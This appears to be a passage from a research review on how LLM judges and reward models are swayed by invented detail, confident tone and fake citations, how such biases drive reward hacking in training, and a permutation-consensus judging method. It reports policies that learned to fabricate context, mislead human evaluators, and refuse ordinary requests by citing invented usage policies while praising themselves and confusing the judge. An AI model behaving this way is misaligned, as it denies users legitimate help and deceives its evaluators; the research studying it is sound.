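### Impossible statistics

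The strongest evidence that models rely on invented numbers comes from a different task. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, the return on advertising, or the prevalence of a disease, depending on the scenario. They varied whether one source, an analyst, stated a bare figure, described a plausible method, added valid statistics to that description, or added statistics that could not be true.

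In one retention example, the analyst reports a rate of 75% from 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple random sample, the interval should extend about

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

on each side of the estimate. The reported interval extends only 0.03 points, which would require a sample of about eight million.

The researchers asked the models which of four sources they would rely on most when the other sources disagreed with the analyst. The models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, and 7% to 36% of the time when the analyst gave a bare figure. Choosing at random would give 25%.

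The invented numbers account for only part of this gap. An analyst who described a plausible method and gave no statistics was already the first choice 62% to 98% of the time. Adding impossible statistics raised that rate from 74% to 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 62% to 76% for Qwen 32B, but lowered it from 97% to 84% for Claude Opus 4.5. The 76–100% range therefore mostly reflects trust in a description of a method, and that trust is often reasonable.

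The effect of the numbers is clearer in a second measure. Pradhan and Goley also asked each model for its own estimate and calculated how far it moved towards the analyst's:

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources).

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. Adding valid statistics to a description of a method raised the score, and adding impossible ones raised it about 74% as much. A model that checked the numbers would have given the impossible ones no credit.

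When asked to review the retention claim alone, all six models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of trials. Even the best model caught the flaw in the advertising claim, a p-value too small for the study's design, only 23% of the time. But in the message thread, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the retention claim's interval in only 12% to 29% of trials, and when they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half the time or more.

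### Why the results differ so much

Added detail reversed 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the source with impossible statistics 90% of the time. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first counts only the correct verdicts that added detail reversed, while the second counts every trial in which the model chose that source, including trials where it would have chosen it anyway. The models and material also differ. Numbers and technical terms in an ordinary answer may influence a judge less than a professional account of a method with statistics attached.

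The most important difference is probably the information available to the model. The bias sensitivity rate counts only pairs that the judge initially got right, so the judge usually had some basis for choosing the better response. In the message thread, the company was imaginary, so no model could determine its true retention rate. Each had to choose between the sources based on how they presented themselves.

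Two other findings support this explanation. Ye and colleagues found larger effects on pairs from preference datasets than on factual pairs, and suggest that this is because the answers in the preference data were closer in quality. Lukassen and colleagues measured how confident each typed decision model was before the change. In all but two of their tests, the change reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. The two exceptions, emotional language and a citation on the better answer, reversed even confident verdicts.

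If this is right, a low rate in JudgeBiasBench gives little reassurance about obscure questions. A judge that knows nothing about the note-taking program, like the models reading the message thread, has no independent reason to doubt the invented menu path, so that detail can decide the verdict. None of these experiments tested that case directly.

### Penalties for hedged answers

An answer that admits uncertainty can lose because it gives less detail or because it sounds less sure. In JudgeBiasBench's assertiveness tests, phrasing the worse response confidently and the better one less confidently reversed between 5.9% and 68.4% of correct verdicts. Tone affected Kimi-K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than concrete detail did.

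Yin and colleagues found that tone had a much smaller effect. When the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones tentative, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 99.0% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B about 92% to 93%. All three did far worse on questions from the same benchmark when the test used fake citations instead of a confident tone.

However, the tone test may have been too easy. One published example of a "hedged" answer, that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, contains no hedge. The test may therefore have compared emphatic wording with plain wording in some pairs.

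A tentative answer in these tests still gives the correct fact, which the judge may recognise. Answer B in the note-taking example gives no such fact. It mainly says that the documentation does not give the setting's location, which can earn credit only if the judge rewards accurate statements about what is unknown. The missing-text trials in EvalBiasBench are the closest to this case, and GPT-4o got half of them wrong.

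### Teaching judges to resist

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse response carried one of the biasing features. To make these pairs, they had GPT-4o write plausible responses that contained subtle errors and displayed the feature prominently, then check that the original good response was still better. They trained a judge based on Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict. They trained reward models to score the good response above both the original bad response and the new ones.

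The training cut the Qwen judge's bias sensitivity rate, averaged over all 12 biases, from 26.9% to 10.8%. Without the special pairs, the same training cut it only to 20.7%. Two reward models, based on Qwen and Llama, had rates of 12.2% and 9.3%, compared with 33.3% and 31.2% after ordinary training. Both lost a few points on JudgeBench, a general test of judges, but gained on RM-Bench.

The judges' accuracy after training suggests that they overcorrected. The Qwen judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones, and the Llama reward model scored 77.2% and 83.7%. An unbiased judge should do about equally well on both versions, because the change is not meant to affect the quality of the responses. These judges did better when the worse response carried the feature, as they would if they had learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. Park and colleagues likewise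 warn that their own data introduces a bias in the opposite direction.

Warning judges in the prompt takes less work than training them. Yin and colleagues told judges about authority bias and instructed them to ignore whether an answer had references. Accuracy on the fake-citation test rose from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma 4 26B. But every fake citation was on a wrong answer, so the test could not measure whether the warning also made judges ignore good sources.

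Pradhan and Goley gave their models a checklist that named the exact statistical flaws to look for. On their scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst fell by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible, but it also fell by 0.18 when they were valid. GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompts produce blanket scepticism is too strong for that model. Qwen 32B relied on the analyst more in both cases when given the checklist.

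### Do judges say what moved them?

Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its own verdict for bias and then decide again. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on fake citations to 84.4%, a smaller gain than the simple warning produced. Of the 106 questions the model first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28.

Typically, the reviewing model identified the fabricated citation and false claim but still found no bias in the verdict. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The wrong answer said that the paper documented a link with vaccination. The model noted that the paper was fraudulent, but defended the choice of this answer as the more direct response to the question.

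Ye and colleagues report that judges' explanations openly gave fake references as a reason for preferring an answer. Explanations often don't mention other cues that influence the judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached labels to pairs of responses, such as a statement that an expert had written one of them, and then swapped the labels without changing the responses. They therefore tested false information about the source rather than invented detail within an answer.

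On factual questions, GPT-4o favoured responses with an expert label over those of unknown origin by 18 percentage points. It favoured responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950 by 30 points. When judging creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the newer date by 71 points. Neither model mentioned these cues in its reasons.

On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the dates more often, in 46% and 57% of their explanations respectively, but both still favoured the newer response by more than 30 points. Mentioning a label also does not prove that it influenced the choice. Qwen3 referred to labels giving the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual questions, although swapping those labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

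## How a biased score teaches a model to invent detail

Selection and training rely on thousands of a judge's verdicts, each comparing a pair of answers. A slight preference for invented detail, repeated across these verdicts, can teach the model to invent detail in most of its answers.

In the earlier best-of-N example, the policy invented a menu path in one answer out of ten. If it invents detail in 20% of its answers and the judge still always prefers those, the chance that the user gets an invented answer is

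1 − 0.8^N,

or 20% with one candidate, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen. Developers normally generate more candidates to improve the chance of finding a good one. Here about 13 of the 16 candidates are good on average, and the judge still picks one of the others nearly every time.

Real judges are less consistent, as their flip rates show. Suppose the judge prefers the invented answer in only 75% of pairs, and so is three times as likely to pick a particular invented answer as a particular sound one. The chance that it picks an invented answer is then 34% with four candidates, and never exceeds 43%, however many candidates the policy writes. The judge's inconsistency therefore limits the damage from selection, as long as the policy stays the same.

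### From selecting answers to changing the model

Training removes that limit because each round starts where the last one ended. Suppose developers train the policy to imitate the answers the judge picked from a large pool, have the new policy write another pool, and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of an invented answer by 3 with the 75% judge, and by 1.5 with a judge that prefers the invented answer in 60% of pairs.

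| Judge prefers the invented answer in | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 20% | 27% | 36% | 56% | 94% |
| 75% of pairs | 20% | 43% | 69% | 95% | over 99.9% |

This calculation leaves out anything that would slow the process, such as training questions on which the judge can recognise invented detail. It shows that a weak bias can have the same final effect as a strong one if training continues long enough.

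Preference training uses pairs of answers. If a developer draws both answers at random from the original policy, 32% of pairs will contain one invented and one sound answer. A judge that always prefers invention picks the invented answer in all of these pairs, and the other pairs don't show which kind it prefers. Whether developers fit a reward model to these choices or train the policy on the pairs directly, the policy becomes more likely to write invented answers.

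In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers during training and an evaluator scores them. Several of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to one question and each answer receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / (the group's standard deviation).

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a judge gives two invented answers 8 points each and eight sound answers 7 each. The average is 7.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the invented answers get an advantage of +2 and the sound ones −0.5. If the judge had given the invented answers only 7.1, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. When answers are otherwise equal, a slight preference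 for detail can therefore change the policy as much as a large one.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). At the optimum, the odds of an invented answer are the original odds multiplied by

exp(reward gap / β).

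With a reward gap of 1 and a penalty strength of β = 0.5, the share of invented answers rises from 20% and levels off at 65%. With β = 0.1, it exceeds 99.9%. A strong penalty limits invention but also limits the useful changes the training was meant to produce.

A judge can teach a policy to invent detail without preferring invented detail to real detail. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A policy that doesn't know where the sync setting is can't supply the real path, so in practice it can either invent one or answer cautiously. A judge that scores real paths highly but can't tell them from invented ones will reward the invention.

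### Rubrics that reward what an answer contains

Many developers now replace a single score with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight the answer earns. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) and kept the other training settings the same. Three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the judges' decisions.

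With the weak judge, the policy increasingly earned undeserved credit. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and measured what share of their weight all three checking models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted text that was on topic but did not make the required point.

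A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three newer models compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what training had changed.

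| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this pattern to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a specific fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward the absence of errors or other unwanted content.

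A rubric writer can list what a good answer contains because the list is short. For the sync question, if the setting were under "Account", one criterion would cover the correct location. The wrong locations include every other menu in the program and every menu a model could make up, so nobody can write a criterion for each. A rubric writer also wouldn't think to forbid a made-up support page called "Managing sync".

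A rubric can include a general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements", but this is hard to apply because the judge must check every claim from its own knowledge. The criterion for the correct location, by contrast, specifies what to look for. Criteria that required judges to verify correctness carried only 3.6% of the weight. Each criterion is also all or nothing, so an answer that has already lost the credit for accuracy loses nothing more for further errors.

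These rules favour answers that make many claims. A policy that can't identify where the setting is can name five menus, get credit if one is right, and lose little or no credit for the other four. In the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose.

However, the policy's claims did not clearly become less accurate on average. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, answers with higher scores on the presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but not a higher share of incorrect claims (a correlation of −0.008). The factual correctness scale counted errors and gave the lowest mark for five or more, so longer answers could score lower at the same error rate. The study is good evidence that the reward encouraged the model to make more claims,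 but weaker evidence that it encouraged the model to invent them.

The researchers did not test their explanation directly by training a policy on a rubric that gives errors more weight. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested how better wording affects judges, without training a policy. In their example, a judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers might accept an invented 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. They had a model write answers designed to score highly while violating the purpose of a criterion. These answers succeeded in 46.4% of attempts with the original criteria, and in 36.0% after Roy, Pujari and colleagues added limits such as maximum scores and descriptions of what not to reward.

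### What policies learned from model judges

A policy can also learn to invent something that nobody anticipated. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. They then used these judges to train policies, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others scored immediately.

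Policies trained with the judges that scored immediately showed the classic pattern of reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

Models trained with the reasoning judges also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on personal habits. It cited an invented usage policy, tailored to ban each request, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The researchers found this in all 100 answers they inspected.

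The approach also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the Llama policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8%. It had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then meet them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as genuine.

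An invented rule is a clear example of unsupported specificity because it gives an exact but baseless reason for a refusal. But the answers also contained self-praise and text meant to confuse the judge about where the answer ended. Liu and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so the invented rules may have contributed little to the scores. The same training on two other base models did not produce comparable results on Arena-Hard, so the method's success with GPT-4.1 was not a general result.

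Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed the problem. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to policies trained with the larger judge and undeservedly high scores to policies trained with the smaller one. A fixed test contains answers that other models have already written, while a policy in training keeps searching for answers that the judge overrates. The policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, which is consistent with their having found such answers.

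### Invented context in a question-answering model

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case in which the judge was given the correct answer. Su trained models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several sources. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and rewarded matches. In one of 16 runs, a Qwen3 4B model's measured accuracy suddenly began to climb after about 400 steps, including on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions the model had not trained on.

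The model had not learned the answers. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the original model. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o marked 50.7% correct, and 16.0% contained the reference answer.

The responses had become longer and more structured, with headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 55% of them included a fabricated "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run. Such a section makes an answer look researched, much like the support page in Answer A.

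Su blames the formatting more than the invented context. GPT-4o reformatted responses from the original model and two other runs, with no instruction to change the content, and the responses' measured accuracy rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. Presentation probably mattered, but the test isn't conclusive. A reformatting model that knew the right answer could have added it, and a stronger reformatting model did produce larger gains on the same kinds of response. The experiment also didn't remove the "Key context" sections while keeping the formatting, which would show how much the fabrication itself affected measured accuracy.

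After Su switched to a shorter grading prompt, the behaviour did not appear again in many further runs. But it had appeared in only one of the first 16 runs, so the new prompt may not fully explain its absence.

### Training for human approval

The best-known earlier experiment used human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human judgments supplies the score. They trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. People with access to the story then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right.

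Training barely improved accuracy, but people approved the trained model's answers more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people's false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In programming, where a simple automatic test replaced human feedback during training, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The model already fabricated evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its fabricated evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

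Later work casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the story, so they could not have recognised a right answer. The policy received such a short extract that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, and it could not learn to answer them correctly.

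Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the question-answering setups, but supplied the full story, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

A further test showed that their explanation, the missing story, cannot fully account for the original decline in accuracy. When they withheld the story again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Their criterion for reward hacking, that accuracy falls as reward rises, is also narrow, because a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance has still gained a higher score without higher quality.

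Wen's team defended the setup in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the same critique. They said that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long text. Withholding the story makes the experiment a poor guide to RLHF with well-informed evaluators, but a closer match for the sync question, where the policy doesn't know the answer and the judge has no documentation to check.

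### How much invention comes from rewards?

Language models invent facts before anyone rewards them for it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that this follows from training a model to predict text well, even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument. Some facts, such as obscure people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a standard estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, then after this first stage of training a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

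This result applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the data. It does not make invention inevitable, because later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model therefore scores best by always guessing, and by guessing precisely, since "30 September" can earn a point where "some time in autumn" does not.

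A judge that accepts wrong answers makes guessing pay even better. If it accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, the same guess earns

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 points.

Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss tests with known answers, so their argument probably understates the incentive to invent details for a reference-free judge.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, and a model that is 60% sure should answer because its expected score is 0.2. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, and the same model should decline because its expected score from answering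 is −3.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most language models, continues patterns in text and has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. Where its training data are sparse, it fills the gap with something plausible, such as a reference that doesn't exist. "I don't know" is just another pattern it may or may not produce. In their view, rewards can reduce invention but cannot remove its cause, so reliable answers require an external check.

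Their main evidence is an experiment with such a check, which compared answers about American rivers and philosophers with a structured database and blocked any it could not confirm. No false answers got through, but a filter that passes only confirmed answers would produce this result whether the inventions came from the model's design, its rewards or both. They also report that models kept giving false answers after prompts and fine-tuning had allowed them to decline. The incentives they tried therefore did not eliminate invention, but may have reduced it.

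Kalai and colleagues predict that a model trained with a score that rewards caution will learn to decline when it is unsure, and so invent less. Ackermann and Emanuilov predict that it will keep inventing on unfamiliar subjects, because it can't tell that they are unfamiliar. The evidence so far supports a middle position. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which models' internal activity helped to predict whether their answers were right, which suggests that models have some signal of uncertainty that training can use. Rewards designed for factuality have also reduced unsupported statements, but have not eliminated them.

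Measuring how much invented detail a biased reward adds requires changing only the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, so the choice of judge caused much of the difference. They measured quality and undeserved credit but did not count invented details. Wen's team trained another model on true correctness, and its wrong answers misled people far less often, but this comparison used the same flawed setup. Su counted fabricated sections but changed the training questions along with the rewards.

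The timing of the changes also makes rewards a likelier cause than sparse training data. The Llama model did not cite invented usage policies at first, and the Qwen model's accuracy scores were unremarkable for its first 400 steps. Sparse data can explain why a model makes up a menu path when it doesn't know the real one, but it doesn't easily explain why a model starts to invent rules against writing essays after hundreds of rounds of scoring. No one has yet measured what share of everyday invented dates, settings and sources comes from rewards.

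## Scoring the same answers in several orders

A judge that compares answers can give a different verdict when their order changes, even though order has nothing to do with quality. This is called *position bias*. For example, a judge might pick whichever of two answers comes first, so swapping them reverses its verdict. *Permutation consensus* is meant to remove such errors by scoring the same answers in several orders and combining the results. Huang and colleagues report that it makes judges more accurate and less likely to reward invented detail.

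Position bias varies with the judge and the task. Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order of two answers, then swapped the answers. Beyond chance, swapping changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for language-model judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for the two judges from 2024. It changed up to 24 in 100 for typed decision models.

Tests on summaries have found much larger effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the better of two summaries. Swapping their order reversed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These figures include reversals that would have happened by chance. Two summaries of one text may also be close in quality, which makes position more likely to affect the verdict.

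Judges also differ in how order affects them. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the order of the summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in one. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in 142 comparisons, and its preference for the second position was much weaker.

Judging answers as a list can make position bias worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared several ways of judging a list and found the most position bias when the judge assessed the whole list directly, and the least when it compared the answers in pairs first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that even a judge that reads one answer at a time can have a similar bias, because the order of the possible scores in its instructions can affect which score it gives.

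### Errors that change with the order and errors that don't

A judge makes an *order-dependent error* when its wrong verdict changes with the order of the answers, and an *order-stable error* when it gives the same wrong verdict in every order. In the note-taking example, reordering can correct the mistake if the judge prefers Answer A only when it reads A first, but not if it prefers A in every position because A gives an exact menu path.

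Small judges, at least, often choose the wrong answer in both orders. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four judges, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objective answers. Swapping the answers changed 31% to 50% of verdicts, depending on the judge. When a verdict stayed the same, it was right only 60% to 69% of the time. Together, these figures mean that the judges were wrong in both orders on roughly 15% to 27% of all pairs.

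Shaik and colleagues also repeated the original order on 100 of the pairs. This changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47. Asking the same question again can therefore completely miss an order-dependent error. The researchers had set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, so the result doesn't show that judges are this repeatable in normal use.

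When an evaluator reaches opposite verdicts on the same answers in two orders, the disagreement does not show which verdict is right, so removing position bias may improve accuracy only slightly. Lukassen and colleagues averaged each typed decision model's probabilities over both orders. This removed the position bias but changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

### How PCFJudge works

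Huang and colleagues' method, PCFJudge, gives one judge the same prompt and answers several times, changing only the order of the answers. It doesn't use web search or a second model.

The judge's instructions are to rank answers by factual reliability rather than general helpfulness, and to watch for major errors and unsupported specificity. For each answer, the judge gives a score from 0 to 100, a short rationale, and three yes-or-no flags for whether the answer contains a major factual error, contains invented detail, and shows calibrated uncertainty. Under the instructions, calibrated uncertainty counts slightly in an answer's favour, provided the caution isn't evasive.

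After K orders, the method matches the outputs to the original answers and calculates four quantities for each answer, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

- **Mean score** is the average of its K scores.
- **Borda rank** gives 100 for first place and 0 for last, with equal steps between, and averages the result over the K orders. With four answers, the values are 100, 66.7, 33.3 and 0.
- **Top-vote share** is the percentage of orders in which the answer had the highest score. Answers within half a point of the top share the vote.
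- **Calibrated uncertainty** is the percentage of orders in which the judge set that flag.

The answer with the highest consensus score wins:

consensus score = 0.50 × mean score + 0.25 × Borda rank + 0.20 × top-vote share + 0.05 × calibrated uncertainty.

This formula leaves out the flags for major errors and invented detail because the judge's score should already reflect both. During development, Huang and colleagues tried subtracting additional points for them, and found that this penalised cautious but incomplete answers too heavily.

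### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores the same four answers in three different orders. Answer A contains an invented menu path, and Answer B is cautious. In all three orders, the judge marks only B as showing calibrated uncertainty.

| Answer | Scores in the three orders | Mean score | Borda rank | Top-vote share | Calibrated uncertainty | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88, 78, 79 | 81.7 | 77.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 66.9 |
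| B | 84, 85, 85 | 84.7 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 100 | 82.9 |
| C | 60, 60, 60 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 38.3 |
| D | 50, 50, 50 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |

A judge that saw only the first order would have picked A by 88 to 84. Over three orders, B wins by 82.9 to 66.9. Of B's 16-point lead, only 1.5 points come from the difference in mean scores, while 2.8 come from its better rank, 6.7 from its extra top vote, and 5 from the bonus for calibrated uncertainty.

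Now suppose that A scores 88 and B scores 84 in every order. A gets full marks for rank and top votes, and wins by 89.0 to 63.7 despite B's bonus. The wrong answer still wins under consensus scoring, and its lead grows from 4 points to about 25, so a developer who treats the gap as a measure of confidence would trust the wrong verdict more than before.

### Results on RewardBench 2 Factuality

Huang and colleagues tested PCFJudge on the Factuality section of RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues. The section has 475 questions from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so a judge guessing at random would score 25%.

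Language models wrote the answers, sometimes under instructions to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each one accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer to each question. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of questions where the two models disagreed, and spot-checked examples.

The benchmark covers factual errors in general, not just invented detail. Its labels also depend on two language models, so if both accepted an invented detail as true, the benchmark could label the answer containing it accurate and penalize a judge that rejected it. More than half of the set uses errors that a model made on request, and reward models caught these more easily than errors that models made without being asked.

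Huang and colleagues compared PCFJudge, using seven orders, with a single reading of the list in its original order. They ran both methods on 300 of the questions with the same prompt.

| Judge | One order | PCFJudge | Wrong verdicts fixed | Right verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.00% | 91.33% | 21 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.33% | 89.67% | 17 | 7 |

The GPT-5.4 result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0025). The Claude result is less certain (p = 0.064), because a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would occur about 6% of the time if the method were equally likely to fix a verdict or break one.

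For the accuracies in the table, Huang and colleagues ran the seven-order procedure three times and averaged the consensus scores, which took 21 calls per question, compared with one for the baseline. With a single run of seven orders, accuracy was 89.33% for GPT-5.4 and 88.00% for Claude. The gain over the baseline fell from 5.33 to 3.33 points for GPT-5.4 and from 3.33 to 1.67 points for Claude.

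### Different orders or just more calls

Averaging many calls might improve a judge by smoothing out random variation. To test this, Huang and colleagues showed the judges the answers in their original order three, five or seven times and combined the results with the same formula.

| Judge | Orders shown | 3 calls | 5 calls | 7 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Same each time | 86.67% | 85.67% | 86.00% |
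| GPT-5.4 | Different | 89.33% | 88.67% | 89.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same each time | 86.00% | 87.00% | 86.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Different | 87.00% | 87.67% | 88.00% |

Repeating the same order made almost no difference, so changing the order probably caused most of GPT-5.4's improvement. Over seven calls, GPT-5.4 got ten more questions right when the order changed than when it stayed the same. Claude got only four more, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did as well with three orders as with seven, so a developer could get the same benefit for less than half the cost.

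This control does not fully explain the main result. Pooling three runs gave GPT-5.4 six more right answers than the single run, and Claude five more. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the original order 21 times, so the additional gain could come from the extra calls or from chance.

Two other details could affect the size of the gains. Huang and colleagues chose the design using smaller samples from the same benchmark, but don't say whether these overlapped with the 300 test questions. They also don't report where the accurate answers appeared in the original order. If those answers were often in a position that the judge was biased against, the baseline would be unusually low.

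The choice of weights made little difference to accuracy. Huang and colleagues recalculated the winners with seven other sets of weights, including ones that used only the scores, only the ranks or only the top votes. Accuracy stayed between 88.67% and 90.00% for GPT-5.4 and between 87.00% and 88.67% for Claude, always above the single-order baseline. Removing the bonus for calibrated uncertainty, the formula's explicit reward for caution, did not reduce accuracy on this benchmark. GPT-5.4's accuracy stayed the same, and Claude got one more answer right.

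During development, Huang and colleagues also tried adding a round of arbitration between the leading answers, but found that simple consensus did better.

### A different procedure for pairs

Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on JudgeBench, but used a different procedure because its questions have only two answers each. The judge compares the answers in both orders. The procedure can overturn the original verdict only if a separate call works out the answer to the question and confirms the new winner.

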